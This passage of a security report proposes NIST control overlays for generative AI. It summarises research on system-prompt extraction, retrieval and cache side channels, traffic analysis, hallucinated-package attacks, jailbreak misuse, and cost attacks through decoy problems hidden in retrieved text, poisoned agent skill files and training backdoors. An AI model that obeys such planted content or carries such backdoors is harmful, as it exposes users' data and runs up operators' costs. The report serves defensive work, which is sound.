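Liu and colleagues, in their survey of the research, favour having the database enforce permissions, but an operator has to find out how the database does it. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows that some widely used databases search everything and then remove the forbidden results. In PostgreSQL, a query that matches hidden rows can take measurably longer. An attacker can use this delay to test whether any hidden salary lies between two figures, halving the range each time. Finding one value among a million takes about 20 queries, each repeated a few times to average out noise. Espiritu and Cash rebuilt entire hidden records this way. Someone who can only type questions to a chatbot has much less scope for this attack, but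 an assistant that writes database queries on request could restore some of it.

Asking the model to enforce permissions works worse than using a fixed check outside it. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), models that leaked less also refused legitimate requests, while those that answered more freely risked breaking the permission rules. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts such a check in front of the model. The check never reads the request's wording, so clever phrasing can't influence it.

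In the catalogue, AC-3 (access enforcement) requires the access check. An overlay should add AC-6(8), so that the assistant searches with no greater rights than the person using it. The overlay should specify that both controls apply before the application assembles the context. It should also specify whose rights count and at what time, because if Mara loses access to a file at noon, her conversation from that morning may still contain it. In a group chat, the assistant should use only what everyone present is allowed to read, a rule that *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies to an assistant's stored memories.

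The index needs its own protection because attackers who steal its lists of numbers can sometimes turn them back into readable text. Liu and colleagues also describe research in which deleted documents could still be recovered until the operator rebuilt the index. An overlay could set a deadline for rebuilding it.

### System prompts are not secret

Users can often get a model to reveal its system prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried this on five commercial assistants. The recovered prompts scored 0.703 on average for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. For Gemini CLI, whose prompt is public in its source code, the score was 0.872. Some of the recovered text included the assistants' rules against jailbreaks, which would help an attacker plan the next attempt.

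Telling the model to keep its prompt secret helps against attackers who have not prepared for that instruction. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), such an instruction made every attack much weaker, but none of the attacks was designed to get past it. In *Just Ask*, even a defence written with knowledge of the attack reduced the quality of the recovered prompts by only 18.4%.

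An operator should therefore assume that a determined user can read the system prompt, and keep passwords, client names and unannounced deals out of it. If the assistant needs to log in to a database, the application can hold the key and make the connection without showing it to the model. IA-5(7), which forbids storing unencrypted passwords and keys in applications, is not in any baseline. An overlay should add it and mention system prompts. Some companies will still want to hide a prompt for commercial reasons, and *PSM* (2025) notes that people buy and sell good ones. A leak of such a prompt would give away some of the company's know-how but would not harm its clients.

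### Links that search engines find

Many chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. In 2025, shared conversations from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok appeared in search results, and one researcher collected about 100,000 from ChatGPT, according to ETV Bharat's *Hundreds Of Personal Claude Chats Surfaced On Google Search Exposing Sensitive Information* (2026). Claude conversations appeared in search results again in July 2026, when people found more than 200, some containing health records, company documents or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

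Shared Claude conversations appeared in search results without anyone breaking into a system. Anthropic said that a link appears there only if someone posts it where search engines can see it. The Swedish site Dagens PS, in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, adds that the pages lacked the tag that tells search engines not to list them. Both explanations are probably right, since a search engine has to find a page and be allowed to list it. The share button carried a warning that "anyone with the link" could view the conversation, but IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Shared Claude AI Conversations Found Publicly Searchable Online* reports that the warning didn't mention search engines.

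The pages soon disappeared from Google, but the links kept working, according to Black Enterprise's *Claude’s AI Chats Made Public In Google Search Results, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). An employee who wants to withdraw a conversation therefore has to delete the link.

AC-22 (publicly accessible content), which is in every baseline, requires organisations to decide who may publish information and to review it before it is published. A share button lets any employee publish a conversation about a client without review. An overlay could apply AC-22 by requiring operators to turn off public links or limit shared links to logged-in colleagues.

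### Logs and how long they last

Conversations are logged even when users don't share them. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported in October that Cybernews researchers had found unprotected online storage belonging to the AI service 302.ai. The storage held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied the files. Leaving storage unprotected is an old mistake, and existing access controls can prevent such exposure as long as the operator remembers to apply them to the logs.

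Logs can also expose documents to people who don't have permission to read them. If a log stores the retrieved passages, an engineer who looks up Tom's question to find a fault can also read the plan. AU-9 (protection of audit information) restricts access to logs. An overlay could extend it by having operators record which documents the search returned, but not their text.

Deleting logs promptly is good practice, but a court can prevent it. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep its ChatGPT logs as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright case against the company. Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025), in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*, report that a district judge upheld the order in June, which also covered conversations users had marked for deletion. According to TechRound, the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September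 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that logs already saved stayed accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from certain flagged accounts.

The plaintiffs also wanted to read some of the logs. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million and hand over only the relevant conversations, but in January 2026 the district judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that the judge called users' privacy interests sincere but considered them protected by the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the evidence. In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

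In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). On 2 November, the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

An operator that uses a hosted model should plan for the possibility that a court will order the provider to keep data beyond its usual retention period, even in a dispute that doesn't involve the operator. The safest course is a contract that requires the provider to store as little as possible and to give prompt notice of any order to keep more. AU-11 (audit record retention) already has a blank for the retention period, and an overlay could have operators specify separate periods for their own logs and the provider's.

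### What a shared cache reveals

A model server can save the intermediate results it computes for the beginning of a prompt. If another prompt begins with the same words, the server reuses those results and starts its answer sooner. This saves a lot of computation when every request begins with the same long system prompt. But if the server shares its saved results among users, one user can tell from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

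*CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes how an attacker exploits this. The attacker has a language model suggest likely continuations, sends each one, and keeps the one that gets the quickest response. In the simplest case, the attacker confirms one word at a time, so a ten-word sentence with 100 candidates for each word takes at most 1,000 guesses instead of 100¹⁰.

According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), three published attacks reconstructed other users' prompts with a 100% success rate. The attacks might succeed less often on a busy commercial service, since *CacheSolidarity* found that signal strength depends on the length of the shared text, model size, load and hardware.

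The fix is to tie each saved result to the user or customer who created it. *Mirage* (2026) points out that complete separation prevents reuse across users whose prompts begin with the same text. A reasonable compromise is to share the results for the operator's system prompt, which is the same for everyone, and separate the results for whatever follows it.

The moderate baseline includes SC-4 (information in shared system resources), but NIST's discussion of the control excludes covert timing channels. An assessor could therefore pass a server that leaks prompts through timing. An overlay should state that saved prompt results count as shared information and that operators must separate them.

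### Topics visible through encryption

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a message's contents but not its size or timing. Chatbots usually stream an answer, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, sees packets whose sizes and timing vary with the words in the answer.

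In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether that sequence reveals the topic of a question. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on only the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies to pick out the money-laundering questions, and tested them on 20 versions held back from training.

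McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. They averaged precision over low and high targets for the share of on-topic conversations the classifier had to catch. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%.

A real eavesdropper would face far more unrelated conversations. For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, a classifier could catch a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

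That projection comes from a small test. For several models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier was set to catch half the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce that drop. Even with no false alarms among 2,300 questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an eavesdropper watching 50,000 unrelated conversations and five about money laundering might catch one of the five and wrongly flag about 65 others. Microsoft's 2025 announcement, *Whisper Leak*, acknowledges that limited data constrains the projections but still calls the threat practical. Watching the same person over several conversations would make an eavesdropper more certain.

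McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, which disguises the piece's size but not its timing. The added text lowered a classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on one model hosted by Microsoft.

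Microsoft says the remaining risk on its service is no longer practical. It may be right, because a small drop in score can mean many more false alarms when the topic is rare, but the test was too small to be sure. Sending tokens in groups of five or more also removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Adding dummy packets reduced the risk somewhat but required two to three times as much traffic.

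The moderate baseline includes SC-8(1), which requires encryption in transit, and traffic to all 28 models in the study was encrypted this way. No baseline includes SC-8(4), which conceals or randomises communication patterns. An operator could therefore meet the whole moderate baseline and still reveal what its staff are asking about.

An overlay should add SC-8(4) wherever the topic alone is sensitive, such as when the firm's analysts are working on an unannounced takeover. It could require random padding, a minimum number of tokens per packet, or both. Turning off streaming is simpler, but users then have to wait for the complete answer, and an observer can still see its total length.

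Running the model in-house doesn't remove this leak. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten downloadable models on their own server and classified the encrypted traffic by type of request, such as summarising or writing code. Their classifier was right 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six types. They used only ten prompts of each type, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise individual prompts.

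### In-house or hosted

The choice between the two variants in NIST's use case, in-house and third-party hosting, mostly changes who could exploit each leak.

| Leak | Model on the operator's premises | Model hosted by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Staff see files they can't open, unless the operator checks rights before searching | The same; if the provider also runs the search, the operator needs evidence of its checks |
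| System prompt | Users can extract it | Users can extract it, and the provider receives a copy |
| Conversations and logs | The operator controls storage and deletion, subject to court orders | The provider may hold a second copy, which court orders in other people's cases can reach |
| Shared cache | Colleagues may be able to test for each other's prompts | Other customers may be able to as well |
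| Traffic patterns | Visible on the internal network, and on the internet if staff connect remotely | Visible to anyone on the route between the firm and the provider |

In-house hosting helps most with leaks of conversations and caches, because the provider no longer holds a copy and no other customers share the system. It doesn't prevent leaks through retrieval, which are the easiest of these to exploit; Mara only had to ask a question. A firm that can't tell which files each employee may open should fix that before it spends money on moving the model in-house.

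A firm that chooses a hosted model can use the SA-9 control (external system services) to put its requirements in the contract. For the leaks in this section, the contract would set a retention period and require notice of legal orders where the law allows it, a separate cache for each customer, and padding or grouping of streamed output.

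## Unsafe outputs from chatbots and image generators

An output can do damage even if it reveals nothing confidential. It may contain code that another program runs, or errors that someone acts on. It may also be exactly what the user wanted but hurt somebody else, as a faked nude photograph does. Conventional security controls deal well with the code and partly with the errors, but they were not designed for requested content that hurts other people.

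### Text that another program runs

Suppose the investment firm's assistant displays its answers on a web page. If an answer contains the tag `<script>` followed by some code, and the application pastes the answer into the page unchanged, the analyst's browser runs the code with the analyst's access rights. The code may come from instructions hidden in a document, or the analyst may have asked for an example of a script. In both cases, the remedy is to escape the answer before displaying it, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning with harmless codes. For instance, the application sends `&lt;` instead of `<`, and the browser shows a less-than sign without treating it as the start of a tag.

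When a model's answer fills a blank in a database query, a parameterised query prevents the answer from changing the command. This doesn't help if the model writes the whole query, because there is no fixed command to protect. The application should then run the query under a read-only account limited to data the user is entitled to see. For operating-system commands, the application can let the model choose from a short list of permitted programs and pass the model's text directly to the chosen program. This avoids the shell, which interprets typed commands and would treat some characters in the text as the start of a new command.

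Sometimes the model has to write its own program, say to draw a chart. The application can run that program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, no network connection and only the files the chart needs. The sandbox prevents a bad program from sending client holdings anywhere, though the program could still draw a misleading chart.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing the application to treat the model as an untrusted component. Any program that receives the model's answer should therefore check it as strictly as it would check text typed by a stranger. Programmers can easily forget this because the answer comes from the firm's own server and usually looks sensible.

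The catalogue already has most of the necessary controls. SI-10 (information input validation) applies to the receiving program and is in the moderate baseline. SC-39 (process isolation), which keeps running programs out of each other's memory, is in all three security baselines. SC-18, in the moderate and high baselines, covers mobile code, which is code that arrives over a network and runs without being installed. But SC-18(5), which allows such code to run only in confined environments, is in no baseline. An overlay should add it and state that code written by a model counts as mobile code, wherever the model runs.

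### Wrong answers that someone relies on

Escaping and sandboxes don't protect against false statements. A model can make these without an attacker, but if it invents a software package, an attacker can exploit the mistake.

A package is a ready-made piece of code. Python programmers usually download packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, by typing a command such as `pip install` followed by the package's name. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. If a chatbot suggests a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails harmlessly. But an attacker can ask the same chatbot ordinary programming questions, collect the package names it invents and register malicious packages under them. A programmer who later follows the chatbot's suggestion to install one of these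 packages installs the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often this opportunity arises. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the output contained an installation command, so they also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 440,445 (19.7%) were not in the registries. Excluding repeats, the models invented 205,474 names.

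An attacker can exploit an invented name only if the model produces it again for someone else. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Restricting the model to its most probable tokens wouldn't remove the repeated names, because they are often its most probable answer.

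*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. Two other studies included the smaller models that people often run themselves. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, and *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested local coding models.

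| Study | Models | Share of suggested packages that didn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial models of 2023–24 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open models of 2023–24 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five leading models of 2025–26 | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | Eight models, Python only | 24.7% |
| *Names Can Hurt* | Local coding models | About 11% |

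The leading models were therefore little better than the best of 2024, although DeepSeek's open model had caught up with the commercial ones. A firm that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its data confidential may get several times as many invented packages.

The exact rates depend on how researchers count. Churilov's earlier figures were about a fifth too high for every model, mainly because they included correct code in which a package goes by a different name from the one used to install it. The 24.7% in the table would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as inventions. The rates for newer models may also be too low, because the prompts Churilov reused had been public since January 2025 and those models may have trained on them.

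All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach users of all five. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were in the registries about six months later. One had carried malware, one was an empty placeholder and another was an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the sample was too small to show anything less than a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

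Suppose a firm's programmers try to install 1,000 packages a week that a chatbot suggested, and 4% of them don't exist. About 40 installations would fail. If people had registered 1% of the invented names, one of these installations would succeed every two or three weeks and download a stranger's code. This estimate assumes that the names the chatbot suggests most often are no more likely to be registered than the rest. That is probably too optimistic, because an attacker would register those first.

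Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists is a poor defence, because the check passes as soon as an attacker registers the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, a classifier flagged 179 suggestions as invented, and about half of those names were already on PyPI. Many resembled well-known package names, though at least one flagged name belonged to a Mozilla project. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, giving the model retrieved information reduced the rate of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. This was the best of the seven methods tested, three of which made the problem worse.

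A fixed rule outside the model works better. CM-7(5), which is in the moderate baseline, requires an organisation to permit only software on an approved list. If the firm's computers can install packages only from a reviewed in-house collection, an attempt to install a package whose name the model invented will fail, even if an attacker has registered that name. An overlay should state that the list covers packages installed by a chatbot or coding agent.

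The firm can check few other answers against such a list. If the assistant misstates ACME's debt, the firm can compare the figure with ACME's accounts, but there is no list of correct investment advice. For investment advice, as for planted facts, the firm needs a person to check the sources before it trades.

### Whether misuse belongs in a security overlay

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on generative AI, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists misuse enablement as a fourth aim alongside breaking availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse enablement means deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner places on its use, such as those meant to prevent harm to other people. Attackers usually do this with jailbreaks, and testers with enough time have generally found some that work even on well-defended models.

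An overlay could reasonably leave out misuse. An image generator can make a fake nude of a stranger while every file stays secret, unaltered and available, so by the classic definitions security has not failed. Security staff have no special expertise in deciding which pictures or texts a company should forbid, and the right rules vary between countries and businesses. For example, a medical publisher needs anatomical drawings that a toy company would block. Misuse is also a smaller worry in NIST's planned use case, an internal assistant for staff, than in a public chatbot.

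NIST's project page, however, offers some support for covering misuse. It describes the overlays as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information and users". The wording is odd, since confidentiality is a property of information and not of people, but it suggests that NIST meant to protect more than files. This is weak support, because the person in a fake nude is usually not a user of the generator. Better evidence is that the page lists NIST's draft AI 800-1, which is about managing the misuse of powerful models, among the documents that the overlays will draw on. NIST's impact levels also already count harm to individuals, whether or not they are users.

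The two sides mostly disagree about who should choose the restrictions, but an overlay doesn't have to choose them. AC-3 (access enforcement) requires a system to enforce access rights without specifying who should have them, and an overlay could treat misuse the same way. The operator would list what its application must not produce and name someone responsible for the list. The overlay would require safeguards that enforce the list and tests that measure how often those safeguards fail. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues could classify methods of misuse in the taxonomy without specifying which uses are harmful, because the same methods often work against different kinds of restriction.

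### The Grok images and the EU ban

In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok became able to edit pictures. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, made without their consent and shared directly on the social network X. Authorities almost immediately opened investigations into X under EU digital services and data protection laws.

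According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, Grok briefly allowed users to generate sexualized deepfakes. If so, many users had no safeguard to circumvent. Much of the episode would then fall outside NIST's definition of misuse, which requires the attacker to get around a technical restriction. An overlay that copied this definition would cover an operator whose safeguard failed, but not one that never had a safeguard. The overlay should therefore be based on the harmful output, regardless of how the user obtained it.

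The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if it intended the system for such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably. Providers must also respond to reports of misuse.

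Deployers, the organisations and people who use a system, have a narrower duty. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material. The investment firm would be a deployer if its marketing staff used an image generator it had bought, but it could become a provider by offering one to the public under its own name. An operator should therefore find out its role before deciding which safeguards it is responsible for.

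The ban doesn't cover everything that caused the outcry. UA.News mentions a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The regulation's preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover that picture, though it might break other laws. An operator that copied the legal definition into its list of forbidden outputs would permit many pictures that its customers and staff would find abusive.

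The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines under the ban can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services. UA.News cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible that day. A voluntary overlay would have even less effect on those sites than the ban, since their business is producing these pictures. It could help operators that want to prevent them and need to know which safeguards to combine.

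### Four safeguards in an image generator

The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering the results. Each has a different weakness, and the preamble gives no error rate for any of them. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk.

A developer can begin by removing sexual images from the training data. A model trained without them will be worse at making them, however the user words the request. But the developer has to remove them before training, and any filter used to find them will miss some. The model may also produce sexual images by combining things it learned separately. Removing a woman's photographs from the data gives her little protection against an editing feature like Grok's, because the user supplies her picture with the request.

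The application can also check the prompt before generating anything. This takes little computation and stops plainly worded requests, but a user can describe a forbidden picture without using any forbidden word. In an editing feature, whether a request is harmful may also depend on the photograph. For example, a shop might routinely ask to change its own models' clothes to swimwear, but the same request is abusive when the photograph shows a classmate. The check would have to consider the words and the photograph together, and even then it couldn't determine whether the person had consented.

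An image classifier examines the finished picture, regardless of how the prompt was worded. It can recognise nudity fairly directly, but the pixels don't show whether the person agreed and may not show whether the person is real. The operator of a public editing feature would do better to block all realistic nudity made from uploaded photographs than to try to enforce the exact legal definition, even though a stricter filter also blocks more legitimate pictures.

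The combined error rate of these checks matters more than the rate of each one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that users make 100,000 forbidden requests in a month. The prompt check stops 90% of them, and the classifier blocks 95% of the forbidden pictures that result from the rest:

100,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 500

That leaves 500 forbidden pictures a month. If the requests that get past the prompt check tend to produce pictures that are also harder for the classifier to detect, and it blocks only 70% of them, the number rises to 3,000. An operator therefore has to test the whole chain rather than multiply rates that suppliers measured separately. The operator needs legal advice before running tests that might produce child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent legitimate evaluation, but only where national law allows a defence for it.

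The last safeguard marks the picture as AI-generated, with a provenance label, a watermark or both. A provenance label is a record attached to the file showing which program made it, ideally with a digital signature so that any changes can be detected. Anyone can remove the label, for example by taking a screenshot. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that a detection program can recognise. It stays in a screenshot, but heavy editing can damage it. The ordinary image-to-image models that defeat artists' protective patterns may well damage watermarks too.

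Either mark can help a platform find copies of a forbidden picture and help a victim show that it is fake, but neither prevents the picture from being made or undoes the humiliation it causes. A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real, since it may come from a program that adds none. The EU's AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

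The catalogue's nearest control for labels is SC-16, under which organisations attach security and privacy attributes to information that systems exchange. Its enhancement SC-16(1) has the organisation verify that nobody has changed those attributes. Neither is in any baseline. SR-4 (provenance) concerns where a system's own components came from, so it is less relevant to labels than its name suggests.

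Most of these safeguards work only if the user can't alter the system. Someone who downloads an image generator can delete the steps that check the prompt, classify the picture and add the mark, without changing the weights. Cleaned training data offers more protection because there is no separate step to delete. But the user can fine-tune the model on the kind of images that the developer removed.

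The EU's regulation makes some allowance for this. Under it, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and open-source release is a factor in judging how a provider should respond to misuse. Fine-tuning a model on new pictures sounds like a significant modification, but deleting the one line that calls a filter doesn't. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and the final version could usefully clarify which changes count as significant. A firm that runs a downloaded generator for its own staff can avoid the problem by keeping the model on a server and giving staff access only through the application. AC-6 (least privilege) and CM-3 (change control) then prevent staff from tampering with the filters that check their requests.

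### What SI-15 can filter

SI-15 (information output filtering) is the catalogue's most obvious control for unsafe outputs. SPARTA's *SI-15* reproduces its text, which requires an organisation to check that output from chosen programs is "consistent with the expected content". NIST's discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings*, gives SQL injection as an example of an attack that produces unexpected output. The filter should detect the extraneous content, keep it from being displayed and alert the monitoring tools. For example, a simple rule can catch ten thousand rows on a page that normally shows one client's holdings.

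SI-15 works nearly as well when a model's answers have a fixed form. If the assistant only assigns each email to one of four departments, the expected content is one of four names, and the application can reject anything else. For free-text answers, a filter could still check for script tags or commands, but escaping is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

SI-15 does very little by itself against wrong answers, because an invented package name or a false figure for ACME's debt looks like a correct one. A filter can catch such errors only by comparing the answer with something outside the model, such as the list of approved packages or ACME's published accounts.

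The wording of SI-15 needs to change to cover forbidden content, because nobody can describe everything that a chatbot or image generator is expected to produce. An operator can instead list what it must not produce. An overlay could then have SI-15 check output against that list and set a maximum share of forbidden outputs that may get through. It should also require the check to finish before the user sees the output. Otherwise, a chatbot that streams its answer word by word would display the harmful part before blocking it. Holding back a sentence or two at a time gives the filter enough text to check, but adds a short delay.

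The alerts are also worth keeping. If one account triggers the image filter forty times in an hour, its user is probably looking for a way around the filter, and the operator can suspend the account before an attempt succeeds.

NIST did not include SI-15 in its low, moderate, high or privacy baselines. An operator can therefore implement the whole moderate baseline without filtering any answers or images. SI-15 is more important in a generative overlay than in the predictive one, because predictive systems often output just a score or a category. The generative overlay should include it for any application that shows free text or images to people.

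## Availability and runaway cost

An application can keep every file secret and still be useless because it is too slow, too expensive or offline. Users can easily slow down a generative model or raise its running cost, since the content of a request largely determines how much computation it needs. If the investment firm runs the model on its own server, one user's heavy requests make everyone else wait. If the firm pays for a hosted model, the provider usually has enough capacity to handle those requests, so the firm gets a large bill instead.

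### The price of one question

Many current models reason at length before they answer. Users often can't see this reasoning, but providers charge for it as output. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_reasoning + L_out)

where each L is a number of tokens and κ is the cost of processing one. Price lists differ slightly from this, because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

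Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An ordinary question to the firm's assistant, with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, costs $0.004 + $0.005 = $0.009. Another question of the same length that produces 30,000 output tokens, including reasoning, costs $0.004 + $0.30 = $0.304, about 34 times as much.

Suppose the firm allows each user 20 requests a minute. Ordinary questions would then cost $0.18 a minute, while the long ones would cost $6.08, or about $8,800 a day. To hold the long ones to $0.18 a minute, the firm would have to allow only one request every 100 seconds, which is too slow for quick follow-up questions. A limit on input size wouldn't help, because both questions have 2,000 tokens. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that attacks of this kind often pass the rate and size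 filters that stop ordinary floods of traffic.

A token budget does work. If each user gets 40,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens a minute, they can still ask 20 ordinary questions in that minute, and no mix of questions can cost more than $0.18. But a single 30,000-token answer would exceed the output limit, so an hourly budget is more practical. With 600,000 output tokens an hour, a user can get 1,200 ordinary answers or 20 answers of 30,000 tokens.

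The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so before each request the application should reserve enough budget for the longest answer it allows, then return the unused part afterwards. If it only checked past spending, a user could send fifty requests at once and all of them would pass before the cost of the first was recorded.

An agent can become expensive even when its answers are short, because the model rereads its growing context after every tool call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that keeps retrying a failed step will have read 2.55 million tokens after 50 steps, which costs $5.10 at $2 per million tokens. After 100 steps, the cost is about four times as much. Providers' discounts for repeated input reduce these figures, but the firm still needs a budget for the whole task as well as for each step.

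### Inputs that lengthen reasoning

An outsider can also raise the cost of answering other people's questions. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid a decoy problem in text that an application retrieves, along with a reason for the model to solve it. In one version, the model had to include the word "true" or "false" in its answer, depending on the solution. The user still got a correct answer and had little reason to suspect anything.

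The most effective decoys had many small steps that the model could check. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, but only 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Across nine models, the largest increases in reasoning tokens were 13-fold on FreshQA (factual questions), 46-fold on SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) and 12-fold on MuSR (puzzles based on stories). The multiple is higher on SQuAD than on FreshQA because SQuAD's questions needed less reasoning to begin with. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens on both datasets for OpenAI's o1, which went from about 570 to 7,150 tokens on FreshQA and from 160 to 7,440 on SQuAD.

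At the illustrative price, 7,000 extra tokens cost about 7 cents. If a thousand analysts each ask 100 questions a day and the poisoned text turns up in 1% of them, the firm loses about $70 a day and a thousand answers arrive late. That harm is minor, but decoys tailored to the surrounding text are more effective. One raised GPT-5's reasoning from 560 to about 15,500 tokens without lowering its accuracy.

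Newer models don't seem more resistant. In a later version of the study, Claude Fable 5 produced 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Part of that rise may just be because newer models tend to reason for longer. Kumar and colleagues also poisoned the skill files that coding agents load for particular tasks. Reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, and all the resulting programs still passed their tests.

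Other papers describe more ways to run up costs. *CODE* (2026) uses poisoned documents in a retrieval store to lengthen a model's reasoning. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted in training, that makes a model's outputs longer. *Chatter Attack* (2026) points out that an untrustworthy intermediary between the operator and the provider could also run up costs by altering requests.

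An attacker with an account can directly send a question that takes a lot of computation to answer. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short puzzles that lead to very long reasoning. Ten models produced an average of 18,759 tokens in response, though ordinary math competition problems already led to about 11,900. A pair of detectors missed 98.4% of the puzzles because they look much like legitimate hard questions.

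Liu and colleagues then simulated a server where one request in ten was such a puzzle and the rest were short factual questions. The table shows the results for different caps on response length.

| Maximum response | Computing time the puzzles took | Ordinary requests per minute, without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 27.4% | 9.65 | 6.90 |
| 8K tokens | 43.0% | 8.69 | 5.73 |
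| 16K tokens | 57.2% | 7.89 | 4.36 |
| 32K tokens | 64.3% | 8.52 | 4.28 |

The simulated server handled one request at a time. Real servers usually process many together, so the exact figures won't carry over. The cap clearly matters, but a 4K limit would cut off many useful answers to hard questions.

Gu and colleagues explain that a cap is still the most dependable defence because it doesn't have to recognise an attack, whereas a detector makes errors that attackers can learn to exploit. The program that runs the model must enforce the cap, because asking the model to be brief, or training it to reason less, lowers the average cost without guaranteeing a maximum.

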